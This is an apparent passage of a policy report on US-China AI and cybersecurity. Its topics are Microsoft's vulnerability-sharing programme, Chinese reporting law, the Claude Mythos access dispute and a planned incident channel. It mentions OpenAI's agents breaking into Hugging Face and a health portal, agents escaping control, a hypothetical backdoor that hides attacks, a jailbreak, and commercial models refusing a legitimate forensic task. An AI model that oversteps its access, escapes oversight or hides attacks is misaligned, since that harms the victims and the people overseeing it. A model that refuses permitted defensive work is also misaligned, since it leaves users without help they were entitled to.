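If the allegations about user data are true, they matter more to a forum than the one against Zhipu, because they describe companies passing other people's information to the state. Yet Zhipu was on the Entity List, while DeepSeek was on no US trade blacklist when the official accused it. A forum that screened companies by the list in June 2025 would have excluded Zhipu and admitted DeepSeek. The list reflects export decisions, so it is a poor substitute for asking what a company does with confidential information.

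### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face needed to examine a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, including the commands and malicious code they had used.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours, which it said would usually take days.

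Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyze the log, so Zhipu received none of the stolen passwords or attack code in it. If Hugging Face had used a version of the model running on Zhipu's servers, it would have sent live credentials to a company that Chinese law obliges to help the intelligence services. The Entity List did not bar Hugging Face from downloading the model, because it restricts only what Americans supply to Zhipu.

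Running a model locally still leaves some risk. A developer could in principle train a model to overlook certain kinds of attack, and a user might not notice. Nobody has reported that GLM-5.2 does this. An investigator could reduce the risk by checking important findings with a second model or by hand.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sherman (2026) treats the episode as a sign of how much the US and Chinese AI industries depend on each other. The episode is a single case, and it mainly shows that the American models were too restrictive for this task. Another capable open-weight model might have done the job as well. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety filters on commercial models.

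GLM-5.2's own safeguards were looser, with mixed results for safety. The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an assessment that found GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of an Anthropic model from February. GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But it would help users develop working cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Users who run the model themselves can also get around its safeguards.

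The centre, which belongs to the same department that put Zhipu on the Entity List, could test GLM-5.2 because its weights were public. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about what the model can do. But Zhipu has never published the thresholds it promised in Seoul, so they do not know whether the company considered the model's help with cyberattacks an acceptable risk.

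## Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme and its Chinese members

Since 2008 Microsoft has taken the risk of telling outside security companies about flaws in its software before the public hears of them. Hugging Face, by contrast, could use Zhipu's model without telling Zhipu anything. At least 19 of the companies in Microsoft's programme were Chinese in 2025, so their record offers unusually direct evidence of what can happen when a developer gives protective information to firms that a state can compel.

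Microsoft found in 2012 that one Chinese member had broken its confidentiality agreement. It looked for leaks again after Chinese hacking campaigns in 2021 and 2025, but no public evidence proves that a member was responsible for either. In 2025 it nevertheless reduced what it gives to companies whose governments require them to report flaws.

### What members sign and receive

Microsoft releases security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. An update protects the customers who install it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw it fixes. Many hackers target a flaw soon after its patch appears, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of China's vulnerability databases for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

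The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives makers of security software early information about vulnerabilities so that their products can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed Microsoft's update. The programme began in October 2008 (Microsoft, 2010) and had around 100 members by 2025 (The Wire China, *Microsoft's Hacking Headache*, 2025).

The programme is open to companies that sell security products and write their own protections for Microsoft's customers. An applicant must sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that it can keep the data safe and tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to third parties. Firms that make or sell attack tools cannot join, even if the tools are for testing a client's own defences.

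Members receive technical details of each flaw and signs of an attack to look for, such as malicious web addresses. They occasionally also get proof-of-concept code, which lets them check that their product stops the attack. In return, they tell Microsoft how useful the information was 10 days after each update, and which flaws they built protections for after 30 days. Microsoft can suspend or expel a member that doesn't meet its obligations.

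Until mid-2025, most members of the programme learned about flaws 24 hours before Microsoft released the update. A smaller group of vetted companies could learn about them up to two weeks before.

### The 2012 leak

In March 2012 someone published code for attacking a serious flaw in Windows. Microsoft had already released a patch, so only customers who had not installed it were at risk. But Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that details in the code appeared to match information the company had given MAPP members in confidence.

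The researcher who found the flaw had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which rewards people for disclosing flaws responsibly. The researcher and the initiative both denied leaking the code. SecurityWeek reported that the leaked version contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so it had almost certainly passed through Microsoft.

In May 2012, Microsoft announced in its *MAPP Update* that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and was no longer in the programme. It also said it had tightened its controls. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done.

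The DPTech episode is the only one of the three in which Microsoft publicly blamed a member. Microsoft had good reason to be careful, since it was accusing a business partner by name. But it found only that DPTech had broken its contract, and nothing in the finding suggests that the company gave the code to the Chinese state. Carelessness or a rogue employee may be a better explanation, since an intelligence service would gain little from having a useful attack posted where every defender could study it.

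### Suspicion after the 2021 Exchange attacks

In 2021 a Chinese group called Hafnium and other state-affiliated hackers attacked users of Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. The Wire China calls the attack one of the worst security breaches in Microsoft's history. Citing Bloomberg, the publication says Microsoft then examined two Chinese members of its vulnerability-sharing programme, MAPP, for suspected leaks.

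The Wire China does not name the two companies or report any finding against them. Microsoft evidently considered a leak possible, but the episode should not count as a second proven case.

Microsoft has removed other Chinese members for reasons unrelated to leaks. Huawei left the programme in 2019 and the security company Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the United States imposed export controls on them.

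### The 2025 SharePoint attacks

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents within an organisation. In July 2025 hackers broke into SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves, but the attacks did not affect Microsoft's cloud version. The victims included hospitals, national laboratories and the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
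|---|---|
| Mid-May | A researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel demonstrates the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June | MAPP members receive a first notice |
| 3 July | Members receive a second notice |
| 7 July | Members receive a third notice, and the earliest known attempts at an attack take place |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases its monthly update, which only partly fixes the problem |
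| 18 July | One group starts using the flaws to deploy ransomware |
| 19–21 July | Microsoft warns customers and releases fuller fixes |

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative gave Reuters the dates of the notices, according to InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. The later dates come mostly from Microsoft, which admits in its *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that the July update had only partly dealt with the flaws.

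The attackers sent the server a specially written request that got past its login check. They then planted a small program that stole the server's cryptographic keys. Microsoft told customers to install the updates and also replace those keys.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) blamed three groups for the attacks. It called two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, Chinese state actors. Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the third, Storm-2603, was based in China, and had found no links between it and other known Chinese groups. Beijing denied any involvement in the hacking.

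Childs thought a leak from MAPP was the most likely explanation. "Someone in the MAPP program used that information to create the exploits," he told Reuters, according to *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* in Outlook Business. The attacks began on the day of the last notice, and several groups had the method at about the same time. Other security experts told The Wire China that both were highly unusual.

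Childs also pointed out that the attackers could get around a patch released only a day after the attacks began, according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*. This is weaker evidence than the timing, because Microsoft links the attempts of 7 July to the original flaws, and the attackers may have found a way around the patch later by studying it.

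The timing also makes a leak from the group with two weeks' notice more plausible than one from a company that first heard on 7 July. Such a company would have had to pass on the details that day, and the hackers would have had to build a working attack within hours. But The Wire China's list of Chinese members does not show which of them, if any, had two weeks' notice.

The information could have leaked in other ways, or the hackers might have found the flaw on their own. The researcher and the contest's organisers had known of it since May. Childs works for the organisers, so he had some reason to look for the leak elsewhere. Microsoft also used staff in China for maintenance, according to BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities*.

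Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating a possible MAPP leak. Such a leak is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has publicly identified a member that passed on the SharePoint details.

### China's reporting rules

A Chinese member might pass on a flaw without intending to help hackers, because Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government. Companies have 48 hours to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology under Article 7 of the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect in September 2021.

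The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes the duty as falling on Chinese providers of network products. Cary and Del Rosso read it more broadly, as applying to any company doing business in China and to flaws in the products a company uses as well as those it makes. They cite Chinese regulators' decision in December 2021 to suspend a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, another organisation's software.

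The rules also bar researchers from publishing proof-of-concept code or exaggerating how serious a flaw is. Before a patch exists, they may publish details only in coordination with the product's owner and the ministry. The owner must then report the flaw within two days, so the government usually learns of it before the public does.

The industry ministry is not an intelligence agency. But Cary and Del Rosso found a route by which its reports can reach one:

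1. A company reports a flaw to the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry must share it with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks.
3. CNCERT/CC has its own database and gives partner organisations access to the reports in it, so that they can protect their customers.
4. One of those partners is the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, which has spent two decades getting early access to software flaws, according to experts the authors cite. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with a link to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

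Reports of flaws can also reach the Ministry of State Security more directly. An official infographic encourages companies to report flaws to a second database, according to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*. The ministry oversees that database through CNITSEC, its software-testing centre.

This research shows that the security ministry can get the reports, but it gives much less evidence of what the ministry does with them. The most specific evidence is older than the 2021 rules. In 2017 Recorded Future compared when flaws appeared in the ministry's database with when they appeared elsewhere, and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. The database's website then removed its historical data.

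Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the maker has not yet patched. It thought the new rules were a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso agree but note that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

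Publication of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, also fell sharply. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred a year in one of its databases from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. The centre may have been waiting for patches, as the rules require. Cary and Del Rosso suspect instead that the industry ministry was not telling manufacturers about the flaws. One foreign firm told the pair that it had submitted flaws in its own products but received no reports from others in return.

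If Chinese security companies can see every report, the system could also help them block attacks before a patch exists, giving them an advantage over their American counterparts. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can enter the industry ministry's database.

The 48-hour rule may not have forced MAPP members to reveal much before a patch came out. Cary and Del Rosso say in one place that the deadline runs from when a company discovers a flaw, and in another that it runs from when someone notifies the company. A warning from Microsoft would start the 48 hours only under the second reading. Even then, a member with 24 hours' notice could wait until the patch was public and still report on time. Chinese law conflicted much more sharply with Microsoft's agreement for any Chinese member with two weeks'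 notice.

### Members that also supplied the security ministry

The Ministry of State Security gets flaws from the industry ministry and also from companies it signs up as "technical support units" of its own database. These companies agree to supply a minimum number of flaws each year. The number of companies grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023.

Cary and Del Rosso say a company in the top tier must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The Wire China gives a lower quota of 20 flaws, three of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for every company and estimated that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. They did not count actual submissions because the database does not credit flaws to the companies that found them.

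The Wire China identified 19 Chinese MAPP members. Twelve were also technical support units, and ten of those were in the top tier, including Tencent and H3C, which the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise partly owns. Alibaba and Baidu were MAPP members but did not supply the ministry's database as technical support units.

Some of the 12 had other connections to hacking. Members of China's first group of "patriotic" hackers founded NSFOCUS, and Venustech hired many such hackers. Legendsec's parent, the large security company Qi An Xin, owned 13 percent of the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon. In leaked chat logs, i-Soon executives discussed whether they could get details of a flaw from the Ministry of Public Security.

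A company can meet its quota with flaws its own researchers find, so supplying the ministry does not prove that it passed on Microsoft's warnings. But it has a conflict of interest, because it has promised Microsoft to keep flaws secret while also promising to supply flaws to an intelligence service. A member short of its quota near the end of the year has a reason to break its promise to Microsoft, and Microsoft would find this hard to detect.

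### Less information for firms with a duty to report

Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025, and this became public on 20 August. A spokesman, David Cuddy, said the change limited access for members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", including China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

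teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that several Chinese companies stopped receiving proof-of-concept code. Microsoft said it would instead send them "a more general written description" when it released a patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

By July 2026, Microsoft's membership page described a slightly more generous arrangement, in which the company shared general information six hours before the patch. The page divided members into four tiers.

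| Tier | Notice before the update | Open to firms with a legal duty to report flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No |
| Validate | By invitation, to help test Microsoft's guidance | No |

Firms in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government can join only the Entry tier, and they receive a general description of each vulnerability rather than proof-of-concept code. They could build an attack from that description, but they would first have to find the exact weakness, and they would have only six hours before the patch came out. Even if a firm told its government at once, the information would soon be much less useful.

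Microsoft applies a general rule based on a published legal duty, whereas Mozilla judged a single company, DarkMatter, on allegations about its conduct. Microsoft therefore does not have to prove that a member leaked, and a Chinese member can accept the lower tier without admitting anything. The drawback is that the rule treats careful and careless companies alike.

The rule also does not cover companies that voluntarily help a security service in a country with no reporting law. If DarkMatter had applied from such a country, only Microsoft's separate bans on offensive work could have excluded it. Nor does the rule cover secret orders, because a law such as China's National Intelligence Law lets agencies demand help without imposing a general duty to report flaws.

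Cary and Del Rosso found that some foreign companies with business in China report flaws to the industry ministry. Microsoft's page describes the Entry tier in one place as being for members subject to a reporting law, and in another as being for members located in countries with such a law. An American security company with Chinese operations might belong in the Entry tier under the first description but not under the second. Microsoft could close this gap by applying the first description and checking what applicants disclose about their obligations.

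The new rule would have stopped a SharePoint leak only if the leak came from a Chinese member. Under the rule, that member would not have received the details until 8 July, the day after the attacks began. If the details came from the contest, from Microsoft's own staff or from a member in another country, the attacks could still have happened.

*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, discusses Microsoft's decision to restrict this access in the context of China's routine use of flaws in Microsoft products. The title overstates the change, because Chinese members still receive warnings.

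### The case for keeping Chinese members

Many Windows users in China rely on Chinese security products. If the makers of those products hear about a flaw late, their customers stay exposed for longer to attackers who study the patch, including criminals with no link to any government. Dakota Cary, co-author of the study of China's databases, told The Wire China that Microsoft had to balance protecting these users against the risk that hackers would use the information. He also accused the Chinese members of "abusing this trusted process", which goes further than the public evidence.

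Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, wanted to keep Chinese members because their participation shows the United States more of what China can do. But he thought Microsoft had done too little to find out which partners behaved responsibly. Mei Danowski, who researches China's security industry, said that NSFOCUS and Venustech were among the country's oldest security companies and had large businesses abroad. She thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose them if they were not on a sanctions list, though that is a low standard for sharing information this sensitive.

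If Microsoft excluded Chinese companies, it might also receive fewer reports of the flaws they find. Chinese researchers dominated the world's main hacking contests for years, until their government stopped them from competing abroad in 2018. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Atlantic Council study found that certain foreign companies reported significantly fewer flaws after the United States put them on the Entity List. Moving companies to a lower tier is less likely to reduce reporting than expelling them, because they would still work with Microsoft and have to follow its responsible disclosure rules.

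## The Chinese request for access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic, the American AI developer, to give China access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic refused. Microsoft still gave Chinese security companies limited advance warning of flaws it was about to fix. Access to a model like Mythos goes further than a warning about a single flaw, because whoever runs the model can keep finding new flaws and choose whether to report or exploit them.

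In June the US government went much further than Anthropic had, ordering the company to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models. But by late September the US and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, which requires them to share far less than giving access to a model would.

### The meeting in Singapore

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, convened the meeting in Singapore. It was a track-two dialogue, in which experts and former officials from rival states talk outside formal diplomacy, and Anthropic sent staff. The Chinese representative urged Anthropic to change its policy so that China could use Mythos, according to *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), a summary in Taiwan's Liberty Times of a New York Times report. The New York Times report appeared on 12 May, just before President Trump travelled to Beijing.

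Neither that summary nor Highload's Ukrainian one, *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, names the representative or the think tank. Their identities matter because Chinese researchers differ in their ties to the state. Some work at institutes that belong to ministries, as CAICT does to the industry ministry, while a university scholar may speak only for himself. If the think tank belonged to an intelligence service, its researchers would be working for the people with the most use for a tool that finds software flaws, and could report to them anything an American engineer said about Mythos between sessions.

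Such researchers can still be worth inviting, because their government is more likely to listen to them than to an independent academic. An organiser can limit the risk by having participants declare their employers and by excluding unpublished technical material from the meeting. A request for access does no harm in itself, and Anthropic's staff disclosed nothing by refusing it.

The request did not formally come from the Chinese government, but governments often use track-two meetings to try out an idea before raising it officially. Officials at the White House's National Security Council were concerned when they heard about the request, and some members of the Trump administration took it as further evidence that Beijing would use any channel to get the best American models.

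One person's request isn't enough to show that. The claim became somewhat more plausible in August, when officials in Beijing were asking why Anthropic denied China the model for normal purposes, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The think tank may have been passing on a view that the government already held, or the officials may have taken up the question only after the request became news.

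### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and said it would not release the model to the public. Highload reports that the company gave access to the US government and more than 40 partner organisations, for defensive purposes only. Under Project Glasswing, selected companies could use the model to find and fix holes in software before hackers discovered them.

Chinese companies could not have joined, because Anthropic had already barred them from all its products. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere whose ownership exposes them to control from China or another restricted country. A Singapore business controlled by a Chinese firm therefore cannot buy Claude, even if it has never worked for the Chinese state. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI in China, called this the first formal public ban of its kind by a major American AI company,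 according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

Anthropic's rule is stricter than Microsoft's because it gives Chinese-controlled companies no access. Anthropic does not have to judge any firm's conduct, but a Chinese-controlled company cannot earn access by accepting inspections, as G42 did.

Chinese businesses, including large technology companies, also got round the ban so often that Anthropic "quietly flourished in China", as Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. Anthropic now requires some customers to submit a government identity document and a photograph of themselves. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after Anthropic announced the checks, though he did not know whether they were the reason.

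Mythos was easier to protect than a product with public sign-up because Anthropic chose its users. However, an outsider might still get in through an employee or a stolen password at one of the approved organisations.

### The arguments over defence and attack

China has a real defensive interest in such a model. Its hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If only the United States and its partners can search that software with Mythos, they will learn of flaws that Chinese users don't know about. The Business Times reported that officials in Beijing feared models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons. Analysts at the market-research firm IDC China called the model a significant threat to Chinese companies, and according to Highload, one commentator said that China was far behind its opponent.

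Wu Xinbo, who directs a centre for American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, linked the concern to a broader Chinese worry that US AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the American government or military. American officials say much the same about DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Chinese worry has some basis, since Anthropic was the first company to put an AI model on the US government's classified networks, as 自由時報 notes.

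It is also hard to reconcile with the request for access. If a Chinese power company ran its code through Mythos on Anthropic's servers, it would show an American company where its systems were weak. China could avoid this only by getting a copy of the model to run on its own computers, which would be a much larger concession than an ordinary account.

The American objection is that defenders and attackers start by searching for the same flaws. A flaw that a Chinese engineer finds in Windows while protecting a bank in Shanghai also exists in Windows computers at a hospital in Ohio. Anthropic could make the bank promise to use Mythos only for defence but could not check what happened to the results. Chinese law would also make the promise harder to keep. The flaws that companies must report to the government can reach the Ministry of State Security, so an honest user might help attackers without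 meaning to.

China can raise the same objection to the existing arrangement. American intelligence agencies also break into foreign networks, and China cannot check that the US government uses Mythos only for defence.

Access would also make it easier to copy the model. In a method called distillation, a developer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accuse Chinese competitors of doing this systematically. In July, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on developers caught stealing intellectual property, after Moonshot AI of Beijing had released a model reportedly on a par with leading American ones. China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in response, The Business Times reported.

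Anthropic had the stronger case for refusing access to the model, since nobody has proposed a way to give China the defensive use without the offensive one. But refusing access leaves ordinary Chinese users exposed, and they are not responsible for what their government's hackers do. Project Glasswing already gives them some protection, because partners that fix widely used products normally send the patches to customers in China too. It does much less for software that Chinese companies write for the Chinese market. Anthropic could offer to check that software itself and report the flaws to its makers, though the makers would have to trust an American company to tell them everything it found.

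The refusal probably gains only a limited time. 自由時報 reported that some American officials and people in the industry thought Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 had widened the US lead over China from about six months to between nine months and a year. Other officials warned that China had caught up quickly before. If the longer estimate is right, the organisations with access had perhaps a year to find and fix the worst flaws before Chinese developers could build a comparable tool.

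### The June order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview, which had similar technical foundations. It released Fable 5 to the public, with restrictions on sensitive questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

Three days later, at 5.21pm in Washington, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Chow described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. Earlier controls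 had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The US government and more than 40 partners, for defence |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Trusted partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after Anthropic disabled both |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 approved US companies and institutions |

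The German broadcaster DW reported that The New York Times had called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain from using the company's own models. As worded, it would also have excluded a British government scientist testing the models for dangerous abilities. Citizenship is easier to check than ties to a security service, but it is a poor substitute for them, since the Americans who hacked phones for the UAE in Project Raven would have passed a nationality test.

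#### Two explanations for the order

Semafor reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report does not identify the group or explain how it got in, and it was unclear how the White House had learned of the suspected access. A "China-linked group" could be a team of government hackers or a start-up that had got round Anthropic's ban. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Because no official has voiced the suspicion publicly, it is weaker evidence than even an official accusation.

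David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave a different explanation the day after the order. He wrote on X that the government had been warned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Sacks alleged that officials told Anthropic about it, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. A person close to the White House told Semafor that the warning had come from Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in touch with the administration. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

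According to Politico, as cited by Fortune, Amodei argued in calls with senior officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a way to remove the model's safeguards altogether. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. This does not necessarily contradict Sacks. Officials could have told Anthropic about the jailbreak without calling it a national security threat, and Amodei could have judged it minor.

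Neither explanation fully accounts for the order. A jailbreak in Fable 5 would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one, so barring foreigners would not remove the danger. The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Suspicion about a Chinese group would explain both the ban on foreigners and the inclusion of Mythos. But a group that had already got past Anthropic's restrictions on China would presumably have hidden its nationality, so the ban might not have stopped it. Checking existing users more closely would have addressed the problem more directly.

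The decision may also have had a political motive. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and it had opposed the administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Sacks denied that these conflicts had anything to do with the decision.

#### The return of Mythos 5

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). More than 100 companies and institutions would get it (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Fable was evidently back in use by July, when its filters blocked Hugging Face's attempt to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

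The result looked much like Anthropic's own arrangement in April, with a longer list of users. The main difference was that Anthropic now needed the government's permission. A forum can therefore no longer assume that an American developer is free to let its foreign members test a restricted model, even if those members come from allied countries and have no ties to security services.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

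While the two governments argued over Mythos, they also discussed a narrower kind of cooperation. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they considered a channel for experts from both countries to exchange assessments of AI risks. Relations over AI remained tense during the summer, and officials in Beijing drew up possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese developers. They were not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic. At the end of August, China rebuked Anthropic and set out terms for AI talks with the United States, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

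Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. The exchanges were "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet China Daily.

The agreement came later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed November talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his name for AI. The Chinese ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using "artificial intelligence".

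Bessent said the discussions could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Either would harm both governments, so each has a reason to warn the other, even though they are rivals.

#### What an incident channel would need

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what the channel might do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had done something similar to Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said one had breached a government health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to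 focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A working channel would depend on several steps that the announcement did not settle:

1. Each government would need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise it might not know that there was anything to pass on.
2. The two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
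3. Each side would probably need technical staff to send and assess the warnings. Triolo suggested placing them in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator.
4. The most dangerous cases would have to reach national leaders quickly. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, gave the example of an incident that affects the systems controlling nuclear weapons.

Sisson also distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. It has much less reason to report an operation by its own hackers, so the channel is likely to work better for accidents.

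American officials could give China a useful warning without handing over the model or explaining how the developer had trained it. They could say that an agent had escaped from a test, which internet addresses it was using and how to block it. But the addresses and the method of attack might expose a weakness in a company's network before the company could repair it. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the governments protected such information.

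A developer that reports an incident to Washington in confidence may not want the details to reach Beijing, and a Chinese developer could have the same worry about Washington. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which details to remove before sending each other warnings.

#### The November talks

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described something more ambitious than an alarm line. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Sharing general advice on how to organise tests would reveal much less than sharing the test questions.

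Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China objected, but the meeting went ahead on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

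Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent discussed military AI and chip exports but not the exchange of testing methods he had predicted. He also did not say whether officials had held the November session of the dialogue, separately from the leaders' meeting.

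## AI firms tied to US, British and Israeli security services

Chinese scholars and officials worry that American AI companies share customers' data with the US government, and several of those companies do have ties to security services. The CIA's investment arm was an early investor in Palantir, a former director of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board, and an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and xAI still signed the Seoul commitments, and Palantir helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance, with little argument about whether such ties should count against them.

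Defenders of these firms usually argue that private companies in democracies can refuse their governments, take them to court and expect journalists to expose them. Microsoft did cut off some of its services to the Israeli military in 2025, and Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. But neither refusal concerned American spying on foreigners, which is what a rival government fears most.

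### Investors, directors, contracts and founders

In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm, was one of the first investors in Palantir, an American data-analysis company founded in 2003. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use Palantir's software to combine records from many databases and search them together. The company has been publicly traded since 2020 and its founders hold much of the voting power, so the early investment is weak evidence of who controls it now. Its current contracts are a stronger tie to the security services than that investment.

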